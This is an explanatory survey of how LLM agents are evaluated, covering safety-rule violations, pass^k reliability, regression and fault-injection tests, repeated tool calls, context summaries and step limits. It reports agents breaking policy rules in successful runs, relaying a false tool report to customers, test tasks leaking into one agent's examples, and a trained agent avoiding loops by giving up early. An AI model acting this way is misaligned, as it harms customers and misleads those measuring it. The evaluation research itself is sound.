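About a quarter of GPT-5.5's successful runs broke a safety rule, as did four-fifths of Claude Sonnet 4's. A test that measured only success would have missed these violations. Some hazards, such as a phone too close to water, depend on exact positions that a plan doesn't specify. The fall from plans to runs may also be partly due to the different simulator and larger set of tasks that Zhan and colleagues used for the runs.

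They conclude that understanding the rules correctly is a prerequisite for safe planning. Much weaker models did fail at both. But among the four models in the table, the two that translated the rules best had far fewer safe and successful runs than the other two, so translation skill is a poor predictor of how safely a capable model acts.

SENTINEL samples five runs of each task, merges them into a tree and checks every branch. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling can miss violations.

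The formal check was still much more reliable than a language-model judge. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 95% of the safe runs as safe but missed or misdiagnosed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. When an agent could revise its actions up to three times, the share of successful and safe runs rose by 14.6 percentage points with SENTINEL's counterexamples as feedback and by 8.5 points with the judge's feedback.

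### Success on average and success on every attempt

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. To measure this, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is suitable for programming, where a user can test several answers and keep one that works, but not for handling refunds, where the agent's other attempts don't help a customer whose refund went wrong.

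If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9 to the power 8, or 0.43. To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts the c successes and calculates

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If three of four runs succeed, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.43, whereas one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 0.90. These are the lowest and highest values possible with a 90% average. *SEATauBench* (2026) distinguishes such agents by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. With k = 3, this ratio is 0.81 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

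Many leaderboards list only averages. In mid-2026 Steel.dev listed Claude Opus 4.5 with an average of 70.2% on τ-bench, which is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 6% to 70%. A very high average narrows this range. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, so the model's pass^8 on those tasks must be at least 94.5%.

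Harder tasks still show a large gap. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents engineering tasks in unfamiliar software and ran each task five times.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit all five times | 9 | 15 |

As with policies A and B in the corridor, the agent with the higher average is less dependable. Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for a user who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra is better for a user who needs the first attempt to be right.

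pass^k usually measures only whether the final result is correct. Xiao and colleagues added the requirement that none of the attempts break any of 37 policy rules, and applied it to recorded τ²-bench runs by older models. On the shop tasks, GPT-4.1's pass^4 fell from 52.6% to 46.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 38.6% to 13.2%.

Claude 3.7's score fell from 59.6% to 0, almost entirely because of one rule. The policy forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and nearly all of its successful runs broke this rule. Without the rule, its score was 59%. Such a breach counts the same as an unauthorised refund in a yes-or-no verdict, so testers need to report violations rule by rule.

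Even a perfect pass^k score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. In τ-bench, repeated attempts start from the same instructions and database, and only the wording of the conversation varies. The tasks can also leak into an agent's instructions. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained test tasks. The leaderboard's maintainers have since stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability.

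### Testing whether an update made the agent worse

Developers use regression testing to check whether an agent still works as well as before when they change its prompt, tools or underlying model. A single failure proves little if the agent sometimes failed before the change too. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to "pass" and "fail". If an agent must succeed at least 90% of the time and succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 70% to 97%. The test is inconclusive because that interval includes rates both above and below 90%.

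Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That number is correct for a drop from 90% to 80% if the old rate is known exactly. If the tester has to measure both versions, each needs more than 200 runs.

A sequential test can stop earlier. To distinguish a 90% success rate from 80% with the same risks, the tester starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 after each success and doubles it after each failure. The tester reports a drop if the number reaches 18, and no drop if it falls to about 0.105. Five straight failures or 20 straight successes are enough to end the test. In Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three scenarios, sequential tests needed 78% fewer runs.

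AgentAssay can also compare how two versions of an agent work, using features such as which tools they call. This detected 86% of changes in a test where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a decline. An agent that learns to do the same job in fewer calls would also look different. Bhardwaj is the tool's sole author and tested it himself. His 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, while his argument about costs assumes $5 to $15 for a complex run. The savings may therefore differ for larger agents.

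Bhardwaj also defines four families of metamorphic relations for agents, including ones for reordered and slightly altered inputs. If a customer lists the same two items in a different order, for example, the refund should be the same. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the tester has to compare success rates over many runs of each version.

### What fault-injection tests measure

Fault injection means deliberately creating errors to see how an agent copes. For example, a booking tool might report that it has changed a flight although the reservation is still the same. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, a tester may conclude that it ignored evidence to the contrary. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, point out that this conclusion holds only if the agent saw the evidence before it first relied on the false report.

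The study used 120 prepared faults in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and recorded 1,191 runs with five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In every case, the agent had a way to discover the error in time. In the main analysis of the flight-change fault, the agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false report |
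|---|---|
| Before first relying on the report | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The agent passed the error on in 72% of the runs, but only 17 of those runs show it disregarding evidence it had already seen. The other 84 may still reveal a fault, since a careful agent might have checked the reservation first. Failing to check is a different weakness and needs a different fix.

An interface cue to reread the reservation also affected the result. When the researchers removed it, the agent saw the evidence in time in none of the 115 runs, down from 54, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

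Other faults did show agents failing to use evidence they had received. In one, the tool moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight and gave both dates in the same message. The agent used the impossible date in all 149 runs. The researchers recommend that before testers attribute a failure to an agent not using contrary evidence, they report how many runs contained that evidence in time for the agent to use it.

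## Repeated actions and endless runs in language-model agents

An agent can obey every rule about the order of its tool calls and still make no progress because it keeps repeating a call whose answer it already has. In the corridor, policy A's return to cell 1 proved that it would never reach the goal. A repeated tool call is weaker evidence that a language-model agent is stuck, because the agent remembers what it has done and may act differently next time.

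### Repeated calls and true cycles

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and returns the same observation. Differences in spacing or argument order don't matter, but the observations must match exactly. A looping run has at least one such call, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

In one example, an agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent ran the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked the server there as visited. Later in the run it marked the server, which broke the loop.

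Policy A can't escape in this way, because its move depends only on the current cell. A language model's choice depends on the text of its history, which grows with every call, so the agent may choose differently even when the outside world is the same as before. More than half of the looping runs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed their task.

A true cycle becomes possible if the program around the model deletes the repeated call from the history. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested a program that deleted each failed call before the model tried again. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the same text produced the same call. With deletion, 80% of failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure, compared with 31% when failed calls stayed in the history. The test used only 24 tasks and one very small model. A model that samples its tokens would escape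 the cycle more often.

### Calls worth repeating

An agent waiting for a job to finish has to check the job's status repeatedly. If the results are "running", "running" and "finished", the definition counts the second check as a loop, although the agent has learned that the job needs more time. If every result includes the current time, no check counts as a loop, even if the job has crashed and the agent checks a thousand times.

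The definition also compares each call with all earlier ones. Suppose a robot checks that a door is closed, opens it, closes it and checks again. The second check counts as a loop, although it confirms that the door has closed.

These cases should matter less in CodeGym, the study's main benchmark, because its tasks are coding problems converted into puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls. For agents that wait on outside events, a tester could leave status checks out of the loop count and limit the waiting time instead.

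### Full histories and summaries

A model can process only a limited amount of text, so programs for long tasks often replace the older part of the history with a summary. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects looping in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 300 CodeGym tasks. The model looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, in 57.3% when the program summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and in 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

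Most of the additional loops involved calls that the agent could see only in summary. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in its history, which is close to the rate with the full history. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the program had summarised. Adding an explicit record of past actions to the summaries hardly helped, and loop rates were between 52.0% and 62.7%.

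The effect varies between models. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs either way.

Planning may also affect repetition. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it chose one step at a time. When it planned all its steps in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. These figures count every identical call, whether or not the observation changed, so they aren't comparable with the CodeGym rates.

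### Whether loops cause failure

Looping runs failed more often in all six models for which Chen and colleagues compared failure rates. All of these runs used summaries.

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Other runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
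| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

This is only an association, since a hard task could make an agent more likely both to repeat itself and to fail. An agent also has more chances to loop in a longer run, and Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 10.5 more actions on average than its other runs.

A separate experiment tested what causes repetition. The researchers took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs, each ending just before the agent's next action, and made two versions of each, identical except that one left out the record of the last call and its result. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it, so removing the record caused the increase.

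The experiment stopped after one action, so it doesn't show that repetition makes tasks fail. It also exaggerates the effect of a summary, because the program in the main tests kept the six most recent messages word for word. Repeating a call is often sensible for an agent with no record of having made it.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested actual summaries on a different model. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. At each of 590 points, they restored the same state six to ten times and let the agent continue for up to five actions. The agent had the recent history word for word in half of these runs and a summary of it in the other half. With the summary, the first action alone produced about 11 more blocked or failed calls per 100 runs, and repeated calls also became more common. Summarising therefore causes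 some wasted actions, at least for that agent.

When Gumaan let the small model act freely, deleting its failed calls from the history increased repetition, as in the CodeGym experiment. Replacing each failed call with a short description of the error worked better than keeping or deleting it, with 16% exact repeats. Another of Gumaan's tests seems to favor deletion. In six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, adding a failed call and its error message to the history raised that call's average share of the probability among four candidate calls from 0.06 to 0.54. But Gumaan had chosen the failing calls in advance, and the models would seldom have made them unprompted.

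### Training an agent on its own way out

To repair looping, Chen and colleagues train the agent on moments when it escapes from a loop. For each looping call, they take the history just before it and two possible next actions. The rejected action is the repeated call, and the preferred one is the first later action in the same run that is a different call and not itself a loop. In the server example, the agent learns to prefer marking the server over searching again. No one has to supply correct answers, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

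The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w|h) / π₀(w|h)) − log(π(r|h) / π₀(r|h)) ] )

Here h is the history, w is the way out and r is the repeated call. The model being trained assigns probabilities π, the original model assigns π₀, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the training responds to changes from the original model. The quantity falls as the way out becomes more probable relative to the repeated call.

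Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 6.1% after training on both halves of each pair, compared with 37.7% after training only to imitate the way out of the loop. The table gives results for five models, all with summaries.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
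| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

Training barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate, but its loop rate fell by a factor of nine and its average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7. A test that measured only success would have missed these improvements.

The success rates also give a rough test of whether loops cause failure. If loops accounted for the whole 17-point difference in Qwen3-8B's failure rates, cutting the share of looping runs by 51 percentage points should have raised success by about 9 points (0.51 × 17), but it rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives an expected rise of about 7 points, and the actual rise was 7.2. So loops may have caused some of the larger model's failures, while most of the smaller model's looping runs would probably have failed anyway.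 The test is rough because the failure rates come from other CodeGym tasks and training changed more than looping.

An agent can avoid loops by giving up early, just as a policy that never moves can satisfy a safety property. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 0.7%, but it took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%. The standard version also gave up early to some extent. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the share of next actions that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%.

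Shorter runs don't explain the whole improvement, though. In steps six to ten of runs that got that far, the share of looping calls fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent typically answered within four steps, it succeeded exactly as often as before. But it also made fewer useful repeats. When an earlier identical call had returned something different, which made another try reasonable, the trained agent repeated the call 36% of the time, down from 52%.

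A much simpler remedy is a program that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier result with a warning. With this blocker, 5.7% of untrained Qwen3-8B's runs carried out a looping call, slightly fewer than after training. But the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 13.6% after training, and its runs were almost as long as before. As with the ban on revisiting states in planning, testers need to report whether a result is for the policy alone or the policy with the blocker.

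### Searching agent programs for endless runs

Even if the model rarely repeats itself, the program around it may allow a run to continue forever. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this an infinite agentic loop. It is a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other costly steps with no effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such paths in the source code without running it:

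1. Translate the code into a common list of loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits, whichever of eight supported agent frameworks it uses.
2. Connect these items in a graph, including links that the framework creates behind the scenes, such as the return of a tool's result to the model.
3. Find groups of points in which every point can reach every other.
4. Keep the groups that an agent can enter and that contain costly calls or growing text. Discard ordinary loops, such as paging through a list of results.
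5. Report a group unless a limit covers the whole repeated path.

An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. One confirmed failure is in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a usable answer, but nothing in the code guarantees that it will, and each failure makes the next prompt longer.

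A limit may also apply to the wrong loop. Suppose one agent writes a report and another can send it back for changes. A cap on the writer's steps ends each draft, but the two agents can still pass the report back and forth indefinitely.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public repositories. The graph search produced 340 candidates, a language model discarded all but 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects by reading the code. The other six candidates had limits that the tool had missed. The most common faults were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

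"Confirmed" here means that the code has no effective limit, not that anyone saw a run continue forever. The model may always give an answer that ends the loop. The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, but the true share is probably higher. By checking alerts from two other methods, the researchers found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. When they ran the language-model filter on the same candidates two more times, it kept only 64 of the 68 failures the first time and 60 the second.

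### What a step limit guarantees

If a program counts attempts and stops at m, the run ends after at most m attempts. The number of attempts left is a ranking function for ending the run, but not for reaching the goal. For example, with a limit of ten steps, policy A's run from cell 2 ends in cell 2, no closer to the goal.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this guarantee on the condition that each attempt ends. A tool call that never returns would stop the counter from reaching its limit, so each call needs its own time limit. The paper's system records a run as "done" only if the work passes a check that the agent cannot alter. If the attempts run out first, it records that the run "halts".

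The guarantee can fail when stages depend on each other. Suppose a failed stage can send work back to an earlier one, and the program gives every rerun stage a fresh set of attempts. If each stage has its own limit on repairs, two stages can send work back to each other forever, each with repairs left on its own counter. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a single limit of R repairs for the whole run, which is never reset. The number of attempts is then at most R + 1 times the sum of the stages' attempt limits. For example, three stages with five attempts each can use at most 45 attempts if the run allows two repairs.

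A limit that is too low stops runs that would have succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger token budgets than usual. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased average success by 11.7 percentage points. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

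An agent that reaches its limit may be either stuck or slow, and its recent observations help to distinguish the two. If its last 20 calls returned nothing new, more time would probably not help. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar signal, ending a run when a language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Such rules can stop an agent that was about to recover. When Chen and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's runs as soon as a detector judged the agent to be stuck, its success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. That difference could be due to chance, since it comes from a single set of 300 runs.
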